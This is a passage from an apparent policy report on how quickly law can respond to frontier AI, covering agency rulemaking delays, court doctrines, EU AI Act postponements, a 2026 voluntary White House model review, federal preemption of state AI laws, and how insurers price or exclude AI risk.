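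In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2014) objects that this test starts measuring too late. Agencies spend years preparing a proposal that can survive a lawsuit, and studies that include this period find that rulemaking takes six to eight years in total. He also argues that most of Interior's rules are uncontroversial, while the ossification thesis concerns rules with large economic effects, usually $100 million a year or more.

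The evidence supports him on both points. At OSHA, more than half the time spent on a rule passed before it was proposed, which a test like Yackee and Yackee's would have missed. At the Interior Department, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished nearly all its ordinary rules within a year but fewer than 60% of its rules on endangered species, which are often contested. However, OSHA's average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, which does not fit the continual slowdown suggested by Marchant's account of the pacing problem.

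A binding rule on frontier AI would be expensive and contested, and the companies could afford good lawyers, so OSHA's record is probably a better guide to how long such a rule would take than the average for Interior.

### "Must" and "may"

Congress can shorten the wait by ordering an agency to write a rule. Between 1950 and 1987, it passed 348 laws that gave the Department of the Interior new powers to make rules. Of these, 69 ordered the department to use the power and 279 merely allowed it to. About half of the orders led to a draft rule within a year, compared with fewer than a fifth of the permissions. After four years, the shares were about 60% and 25%.

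Yackee and Yackee (2016) found a similar effect across several agencies over forty years. Many grants of power never led to a binding rule, though mandatory wording made a rule more likely.

The main reason is presumably that people who wanted the rule can sue an agency that ignores an order from Congress, but they have a much weaker case if the law says only that the agency "may" act. When Interior had a choice, its speed depended more on its staff, workload and experience. One-party control of Congress and the presidency made no detectable difference.

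These figures may exaggerate the effect of the wording, since Congress may require rules mostly when they are urgent or easy to write. They also cover only the time up to the first draft, not comments, final review or lawsuits. Pierce adds that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets. That is compatible with GAO's findings on OSHA, because an agency can miss a deadline and still finish years earlier than it would have without one.

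Legislators could apply the lesson to AI bills by changing "may" to "must", which would add nothing to the budget but could lose the votes of members who would rather leave the matter open.

### Old statutes and new technology

Agencies sometimes try to regulate a new technology under an old law instead of waiting for a new one. The Supreme Court has made this harder.

Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), after fishing companies objected to paying for the federal observers on their boats, a cost that the 1976 fisheries law did not clearly assign to them. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's view persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency.

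Under *Chevron*, courts upheld opposite readings of the same 1996 law as successive administrations disagreed over whether the government could regulate broadband like the telephone network. In January 2025, a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the latest rules that treated it that way. Without *Chevron*, companies gain some stability, but agencies lose much of their freedom to adapt old definitions to new products.

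The "major questions" doctrine also limits agencies, by requiring clear authorisation from Congress for any claimed power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject the EPA's claim that the Clean Air Act let it push electricity generation away from coal. A few months earlier, the Court had blocked an emergency OSHA standard, issued only about ten weeks before, that required large employers to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested. Emergency standards were supposed to let OSHA act quickly, but as of a 2012 GAO report, OSHA had not issued one since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence too hard to assemble.

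Losing such a case can add years to the lag. In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration claimed the power to regulate cigarettes under a 1938 law. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000, and Congress did not grant the power until 2009.

An agency that tried to license AI models under a general consumer or trade law would probably lose too. It would have a much stronger case against a company that lied about a model's safety, because those laws plainly forbid that sort of conduct. The two doctrines do little to weaken Dickinson's position, since courts can still apply negligence or fraud law to AI. They are a bigger problem for the hope that agencies could build oversight step by step without Congress.

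### Europe's postponed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act has already passed, so it is the best available case of lag after enactment. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023) notes that negotiators were still fighting over the late addition of general-purpose models in the final weeks of talks. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were to start later.

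The EU then postponed some of them. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, six days before the main rules on "high-risk" systems would have started to apply. The timetable in the European Union's *Final provisions* (2024) compares with the current one as follows.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
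|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as some in law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

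The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the problem to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the bodies for supervision and product checks. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the standards before the duties began. That is reasonable, because a company can't easily show that it complies with a general requirement until someone has specified how to measure compliance. It also means that standards writers who finish late could delay a law that parliaments had already passed.

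The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses will apply six years and eight months after the Commission proposed them, and forty months after the act entered into force. The duties for general-purpose models, which legislators thought of last, have applied since August 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the amendment did not suspend these duties. For the first year, however, the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them.

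Legislators adopted the postponement less than eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. They used the same law to ban the AI systems that produce abusive images, so Europe can act quickly when a law eases a burden on companies or, like the Take It Down Act, forbids something hardly anyone defends. Even the new ban lets providers keep developing the general ability of AI systems to generate or alter images, video and audio, according to its preamble. They may not put a system on the market if they intend it to produce the abusive images, or if it foreseeably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards.

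### Executive Order 14409

Presidents can move much faster if they ask for cooperation instead of requiring it. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had planned to sign a stronger version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) traces the earlier draft partly to Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, considered too dangerous to release publicly.

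*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for reviewing the models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Because the review comes before this limited release, the public may have to wait longer for the model.

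CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August, two months after the order. OSHA's fastest standard took 15 months. But officials did not publish a proposal, invite comments or release the final text. Ten weeks later, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

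The order rules out any mandatory licensing or permit for new models, and a developer who declines the review breaks no law. Still, Conner calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes it as voluntary but with "mandatory implications".

In practice, a voluntary review could work like a licence if developers expected trouble for skipping it, and they have some reason to expect it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, but does not identify the legal power behind that demand. A company that depends on the government's goodwill might well accept a 30-day review to keep it.

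Still, an ordinary licensing law requires official approval before release, and the order does not. Such a law would also make the standard public and let rejected applicants appeal. Developers under this framework may face some of the pressure of licensing without those protections, and the public cannot check whether officials let a dangerous model through. The Congressional Research Service also warns that the review could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review time is too short.

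The arrangement is also easy to undo. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, it depends on money that agencies already have, and a later president could revoke it in a day. Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 AI order less than fifteen months after it was issued.

### Investigations under existing powers

An agency can act quickly and with legal force if it uses a power it already has. In 2009, OSHA cited a large retailer after holiday shoppers crushed a worker to death. OSHA had no standard on crowds, so it relied on employers' general duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards.

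The Federal Trade Commission is similarly investigating AI companies. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The investigation had begun that summer, and the commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

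A company must comply with a subpoena or contest it, whereas the White House review is voluntary. The commission is relying on its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which Congress gave it in 1938. Writing a general rule for the industry would be much harder, because in 1975 Congress made the commission's procedure for writing rules on such practices more demanding than the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

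The commission can learn a lot from the documents in its investigation, but it generally keeps them confidential, so other developers and the public may learn little before a case or settlement. A settlement would bind only the company that signed it. The commission would also have to show that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. That standard is a poor fit for a model that mainly endangers people who never used it.

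Aviation regulators have a stronger power, since they can order every airline to ground a type of aircraft, and can do it within days. They can do so because Congress passed the necessary law long before any particular crash. Congress has given no agency a comparable power over AI models, though the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would be a start.

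## Whether the fight over preemption delays a response

American states can regulate AI without waiting for Congress. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that 46 states enacted at least one AI law in 2025. Federal law can override state laws, which is called preemption, so anyone drafting a national AI bill has to decide which state laws to override. That choice can lose the bill the votes it needs and so delay a federal response. But state laws might also lead Congress to act sooner, because companies that dislike them ask Congress for a milder law.

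### Floors, ceilings and implied conflicts

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. In express preemption, Congress specifies in the statute which state laws it displaces. In implied preemption, the statute does not settle the matter, but a judge can conclude that it displaces a state law because nobody could obey both laws, because the state law would frustrate the federal law's purpose, or because Congress has regulated the whole field. Nuclear safety is such a field, but the Supreme Court upheld California's moratorium on new reactors in 1983 because the state gave economic reasons for it.

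Congress can also choose how much state law to displace. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may set a higher one. Federal rules for medical devices are closer to a ceiling. A 1976 law bars states from adding different "requirements" to the federal ones, and in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the Supreme Court held that these include the duties courts enforce in negligence suits. A patient injured by a device that went through the full federal approval process therefore usually can't sue over its design. A broadly worded ceiling for AI could block similar suits. That would undercut Dickinson's case for relying on existing law, since most American injury law is state law.

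AI companies want a federal ceiling on state rules because they train a model once and sell it everywhere. Building a separate version for one state is expensive, so the strictest state may end up setting the rule for the whole country. Companies would also rather argue with one legislature than with fifty, particularly when that one is Congress, where a bill can be blocked at many points.

Many state officials want a floor because they have already passed laws and expect little from Congress. A ceiling would also be hard to undo. If a new danger appeared after Congress had imposed one, the states could not respond and Congress might be unable to act.

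### Spam and food labels

Two federal laws suggest that a strict state law can push Congress into acting.

Members of Congress had introduced bills against junk email since the late 1990s without passing any. In September 2003, California banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it, and let recipients sue for $1,000 a message. The ban was due to start on 1 January 2004, but President George W. Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on 16 December 2003. The act allowed companies to send unsolicited messages until the recipient told them to stop, and gave ordinary recipients no right to sue. It also overrode state laws on commercial email, except for rules against falsehood and deception, so California's ban never had any effect.

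Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required labels on genetically engineered food from 1 July 2016. The House voted in 2015 to override such laws and leave labelling voluntary, but a similar bill failed in the Senate in March 2016. Food manufacturers then had to relabel products for a state of about 625,000 people or stop selling there. Senators reached a compromise within months, and President Obama signed it on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. The federal law made disclosure compulsory nationwide but let companies print a scannable code instead of plain words.

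Vermont's law pushed Congress to act sooner, but the federal law preempted it at once, and Vermont shoppers lost a mandatory label they already had. The Department of Agriculture issued its rule in December 2018, and companies did not have to comply until January 2022. For almost five and a half years, federal law stopped states from requiring their own labels and did not yet require any itself.

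The spam case is slightly weaker evidence than it appears from the dates. A Senate committee had approved the federal bill in June 2003, before California acted, so the deadline probably only sped up the last steps. In both cases, the companies got something milder than the strictest state law, which is presumably why they wanted Congress to act.

### The privacy bill of 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act is the best evidence for the opposite hypothesis, that disputes over preemption block federal law. The bill would have limited what companies could do with personal data and overridden most state privacy laws. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2, an unusually wide margin for a broad technology bill. Both no votes came from California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said the bill did not guarantee the same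 protections as her state's law, and she never brought it to a vote. It lapsed in January 2023.

The bill had another problem besides preemption. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak, so it might have died in the Senate even with Pelosi's support.

An obvious difference between the cases is that the spam and food laws had a deadline. Both passed within weeks of a state law taking effect. By the summer of 2022, California's privacy law had been in force for two and a half years, companies had already paid to comply, and Californians had rights they could lose.

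But a deadline alone was not enough to make Congress act. California passed its privacy law in June 2018, with a start date of January 2020. In September 2019, the heads of 51 large companies asked Congress for a national law. Congress did not pass one, even though the companies had plenty of money and a strict state law to object to.

It seems to matter more whether the people who would lose from preemption control a veto point. Vermont has one of the House's 435 members. California has by far the largest delegation, and one of its members, Nancy Pelosi, was Speaker both when the state's privacy law took effect and in 2022. California's delegation was also by far the largest in 2003, but the Speaker then came from Illinois, and nobody had yet used the state's spam ban. The issues also differ, since few people defend spam, whereas whole industries depend on personal data. Four episodes are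 too few to tell these explanations apart.

The fight over AI preemption looks more like the one over privacy than the one over spam. California's law on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, took effect in January 2026, and the companies are already complying. New York has a similar law, and Chuck Schumer, who will lead the Senate in 2027, represents that state. An AI bill that overrode both laws would therefore need support from some of the lawmakers whose states would lose the most.

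### From a moratorium to a floor

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill by a single vote. The bill would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz and then withdrew her support. On 1 July, the Senate struck the provision by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because Cruz, the ban's leading supporter, also voted to strike it once the deal collapsed.

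This moratorium on state laws had no federal safety rules attached, so its defeat did not delay any. The defeat did show that senators of both parties would resist preempting state laws without setting federal rules to replace them.

Republican leaders also failed to get a similar ban into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aimed to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. A president cannot override state law by decree, and the order does not itself preempt any state law, as VanDruff and Gorecki (2025) pointed out in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" in court, and the Commerce Department to list those it considered problematic. It also threatened to withhold broadband money and other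 grants from states with AI laws, according to Fortune (2026), although the White House said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws on AI safety and discrimination. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the proposal, while Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) noted that the plan put the administration in conflict with states led by both parties.

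On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a bipartisan bargain in a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. In return, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The largest developers would also have faced audits twice a year.

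Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that it turned the existing floor into a federal ceiling. The Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

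On frontier safety alone, the draft came close to meeting that test. It required two audits a year, for example, while Illinois legislators had asked for one. But it would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and it would have barred states from tightening their rules on development for three years, whatever happened in the meantime. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and Fortune reported that key Republicans also criticized it harshly.

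By September, Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating a Senate version. They were discussing a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would also have let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court, and would have overridden state AI laws. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, said the main fight was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The talks stalled later that month, before the senators had published any text.

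The September talks are therefore only modest evidence that preemption blocks federal law. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, also describes a dispute over how far the safety rules should go, which would have existed even if no state had passed an AI law. The June draft is stronger evidence, because both safety groups that Roll Call quotes objected to preemption.

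In November, after the Democrats won the midterms, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors proposed a floor instead, meaning federal minimum standards that states could exceed. This removes the most damaging objection to the June draft, but also companies' main reason to support a federal bill, since they would take on new national duties and keep the state ones. A bill with a floor may win more Democratic votes but lose the Republican votes it needs to end a filibuster, and Trump has asked for the opposite of a floor.

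### What the courts have decided

Neither of the two most prominent challenges to state AI laws in 2026 has produced a ruling on preemption. Congress has passed no general AI statute, which is a problem for the task force because implied preemption requires a federal law for the state law to conflict with.

The Justice Department therefore planned to argue, in part, that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce between states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the affected farms were outside the state. A state AI law that treats local and outside companies alike would probably survive a similar challenge.

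In a proposed policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission argued that its 1914 statute against unfair and deceptive practices, as later amended, could displace state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. The commission published the statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the deadline in Trump's order, according to Tech Policy Press. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of preemption doubted the statement would work. State consumer protection laws have operated alongside the federal one for decades, and after *Loper Bright*, judges don't have to accept the commission's reading of its statute.

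Elon Musk's company xAI brought the two best-known challenges, and the Justice Department supported both. In April 2026, the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act. It argued, among other things, that the Act's exemption for systems used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination authorised unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires (Barnes & Thornburg describe the argument). This equal protection claim would apply even if states were free to regulate AI.

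The second suit attacked a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which generate realistic intimate images of people. The ban took effect on 1 August 2026 and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that it violated the First Amendment's free speech protection, and the Justice Department filed in support, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not say whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

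Existing federal law has displaced a state AI law at least once. In August 2025, a federal judge in California held that Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites, overrode a state law requiring large platforms to remove deceptive election deepfakes. Section 230 expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. The ruling protects sites that host other people's content, but offers much less protection to a company whose own model generated the content.

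### Whether federal pressure slowed the states

State legislators introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99, according to MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 144. The share enacted fell from about 16% to 12%, which is still several times the share of all bills that Congress passes.

Most of these laws required little of AI companies. Of the 144 enacted in 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 22 applied only to government bodies and 27 imposed no duties on anyone. Only 28 placed specific duties on private developers or deployers, so the headline totals make the patchwork look much bigger than it is.

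Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, uses a different count, with 159 AI laws for 2025. By that count, states enacted 109 in the first half of 2026, down from 121 in the same period of 2025. The number of states enacting them fell much more sharply, from 39 to 29, so the average among states that passed any rose from about 3.1 laws to 3.8.

Part of the fall comes from the legislative calendar, though Trump's order, which came just before the 2026 sessions began, may also have contributed. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so none of them was likely to pass an AI law in 2026 whatever the federal government did. All four passed AI laws in 2025, so they could account for four of the ten missing states. Some other legislatures hold shorter sessions in even years, and legislators may see less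 need for another AI law when their state has just passed one.

Federal threats did not clearly deter states from passing AI laws. If they had, one might expect Republican states and states with a lot of broadband money at stake to be the least likely to pass one. By July, about 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. States without a new law had more broadband money at stake on average, $921 million compared with $742 million for states with one, but that difference depends on California. Once California passes a law, as Babwah Brennen expected it to, the averages become $780 million for states without a new law and $874 million for states with one.

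The White House also directly pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState.ai's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Such pressure could stop a particular bill without noticeably changing national averages.

Federal pressure may have had more effect on which subjects states chose to regulate. Fourteen states, eight of them under full Republican control, enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products in the first half of 2026. Only California and New York had done so in 2025. States also passed 28 laws on data centres. Trump's order had listed child safety and data centres among the subjects states could keep regulating. Broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, and only Illinois was close to joining California and New York in having a full frontier safety law. Babwah Brennen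 notes that chatbots and data centres would have drawn attention in any case, so it is hard to say how much of this shift the order caused.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024, and no company has yet had to comply with it. The act covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to assess risks and take care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime" and wanted changes before it took effect.

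Colorado's AI law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators could not agree on amendments in their 2025 session, and in an August special session they moved the date to 30 June 2026 to give themselves more time, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025). In October, Governor Polis convened a group that included consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies. The group unanimously proposed a replacement for the law in March 2026, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026).

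Once the interested parties had agreed, the legislature moved quickly. Digital Policy Alert lists the replacement bill as under deliberation on 1 May and passed on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later. The new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments. Businesses must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision. If the decision is unfavourable, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can ask to have wrong data corrected and the decision reviewed by a human. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the change as a dramatic narrowing.

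The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after the original act, and enforcement may start even later. In April 2026, Colorado's attorney general and xAI jointly asked the federal court to pause enforcement, and the court agreed. The order protects conduct up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and covers any replacement law passed that session. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so if the order is still in place in January, nobody will be able to penalise a violation. In October, enforcement was still suspended and the attorney general was preparing a hearing on the detailed rules, as Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

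Federal pressure explains only the later part of this delay. Colorado postponed its act about three and a half months before Trump's order and nearly eight months before the Justice Department joined the suit. The governor's doubts and the industry's lobbying preceded both. A federal floor would let states go further but would not require them to. Businesses that lose in Congress can still win at the state level.

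### One national rule or many state ones

The best argument for uniform rules is that complying with each state's law has fixed costs. A company has to read the law, hire lawyers and keep separate records whether it has ten customers in the state or ten million. In a hypothetical case where ten states each impose rules that cost $100,000 a year to follow, the $1 million total would be 10% of revenue for a firm with sales of $10 million, but 0.01% for a firm with sales of $10 billion. Although the largest AI companies complain most about a patchwork of state laws, it could therefore protect them from competition.

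There is also a democratic argument for uniform rules. If California's rules decide how a company trains a model used nationwide, people in Ohio live under a law their representatives had no part in making. Catastrophic risks also cross state lines. States have no classified intelligence on biological weapons and few experts who could judge whether a model helps people make them, so a national office could do that work better than fifty small ones.

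The strength of these arguments for preemption depends on which laws Congress would override. Fixed costs are hardest on small firms under laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses that use AI in hiring or lending. But the June draft would have kept laws on the use of AI and overridden laws on its development, including frontier safety laws aimed at very large companies. It would have freed start-ups from California's training-data law but little else, and the biggest developers would have gained most.

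Supporters of state experimentation usually cite the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. One state's mistake stays fairly small, and other states can copy what works. States have moved first in the past, as they did on workers' compensation. Many of the chatbot laws of 2026 likewise built on what California and New York had passed the year before, and their differing rules on age checks and parental controls could now be compared.

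A state experiment shows whether a policy works only if someone runs it and measures the results. Colorado dropped its requirement for impact assessments before any company had to carry one out, so other states learned that such a law is hard to keep but not whether it reduces discrimination. Brandeis's condition that an experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country also fails for the most dangerous models. If one state's lax rules let a developer release a model that helps someone start an epidemic, people in every state are at risk.

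A federal floor suits that kind of danger because it protects everyone from the laxest state's rules while letting other states try stricter ones. Companies would still have duplicate paperwork, but Congress could reduce it by letting them file one report that satisfies both federal and state law where the requirements are the same.

A ceiling could also work if Congress timed it better than it did for food labels. The June draft would have lifted its preemption after three years, but OSHA's major safety standards took nearly eight years on average to complete. Any part of the federal scheme that depended on new agency rules might still have been unfinished when the states regained their powers. Congress could instead let each part of the ceiling begin only when a matching federal duty was in force. People would keep their state's protection until then, and companies that wanted uniform rules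 would have a reason to help the agency finish them.

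## Whether insurers can restrain AI before the law does

Insurers can respond to a new risk without a vote in Congress or a state legislature. They can raise the price of cover, require precautions or refuse to cover the risk, and most business policies come up for renewal every year. If they did this well, they could shorten institutional lag by imposing something like safety rules before any legislature wrote them. That depends partly on whether they can price the risks of AI.

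### How insurers set a price

An insurer starts by estimating how many claims it will receive and how much the average claim will cost. Suppose 1,000 firms buy a policy, 20 of them claim in a year, and the average claim costs $250,000. The expected loss is $5,000 per firm (20 ÷ 1,000 × $250,000). The insurer then adds a margin for expenses, profit and the risk of a bad year. If it wants claims to use up 60% of its premiums, it charges about $8,300 ($5,000 ÷ 0.6). Insurers usually aim for between 40% and 60%, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, and so has an interest in that market's growth.

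Both estimates normally come from past claims, and a short record is unreliable because an insurer that expects 20 claims could have 15 or 25 by chance. Actuaries therefore decide how much weight, or credibility, an insurer may give its own record. Under the classical standard, a record gets full weight if there is a 90% probability that the number of claims is within 5% of its true average. When claims arrive independently, the typical random error in a count of *n* claims is √*n*, or 1/√*n* as a proportion. A 90% probability corresponds to 1.645 times that error, so 1.645/√*n* must be no more than 0.05. *n* must therefore be at least (1.645 ÷ 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims.

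An insurer with 40 AI claims gives its record a weight of √(40 ÷ 1,082), or about 0.19. The other 0.81 goes to another estimate, such as one based on ordinary software policies. If the expected loss is $5,000 based on the AI claims and $8,000 based on the software policies, the insurer would use about $7,400, a figure that mostly reflects products that are not AI.

At 40 claims a year, the insurer would need 27 years to reach the full standard, and by then its earliest claims would concern long-obsolete models. The standard also covers only the number of claims. If the standard deviation of their cost is twice the average, the insurer needs five times as many claims, or about 5,400.

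Insurers can shorten the wait by pooling their records, since 27 companies with 40 claims each would have enough in a year. But they would have to record which claims involved AI. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that nobody collects or discloses such data in a standard way, and that AI's part in a cyberattack, for example, can be hard to prove. The incident reports sought by supporters of incremental oversight would therefore help insurers too.

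Pooling claims does little to help insurers estimate the risk of catastrophes, because there may be no claims to pool. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of ten years without one is e^(−10*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is 0.30. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above 0.30 a year, or about one every three years. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a rate of more than one a century.

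Insurers can sometimes price a rare disaster without a record of claims. Trout cites a 1981 study that used nuclear insurance premiums to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. But reactor insurers could inspect the equipment and knew roughly how it might fail, whereas even AI developers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. An essay in AI Frontiers suggests a more modest start, in which the government would give insurers hypothetical AI disasters and ask them to estimate the losses, as it already does for terrorism.

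All of these calculations assume that claims are independent. If 1,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, and the losses are unrelated, the insurer pays about ten claims a year and very rarely more than twenty. If all the firms rely on one AI model that fails everywhere at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $1 billion in about one year in a hundred. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, regard this dependence on a few models as the only truly new problem that AI poses for insurers.

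### What insurers have done about AI

Until recently, most insurers did nothing about AI risk. Older business policies rarely mention AI, so they may cover losses from it by default, which the industry calls "silent" cover. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, gives the example of a cyber or property policy that might cover losses when an AI logistics system breaks down and disrupts a supply chain. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so an insurer whose policy doesn't mention AI may have to pay for a risk it never priced.

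Insurers can remove that uncertainty with an exclusion, a clause that says a policy doesn't cover a certain kind of loss. Verisk, a data company whose standard forms much of the American industry uses, issued three for generative AI, effective January 2026. One excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy when they arise from generative AI. Another excludes only the defamation-type harms, and the third applies to injury and damage caused by a firm's products or completed work. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes them alongside new exclusions for assault and human trafficking, so they were part of a fairly routine update.

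The definition is wide enough to include any trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. A shop whose chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice could lose its cover as easily as the chatbot's developer.

Insurers have also written their own AI exclusions. In 2025, W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. It excludes claims arising from the use or development of AI, and even from a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

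State insurance commissioners review the wording of many commercial policies, and they have mostly allowed insurers to exclude AI losses. By April 2026, they had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, The Information reported. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites that report in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* and adds that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

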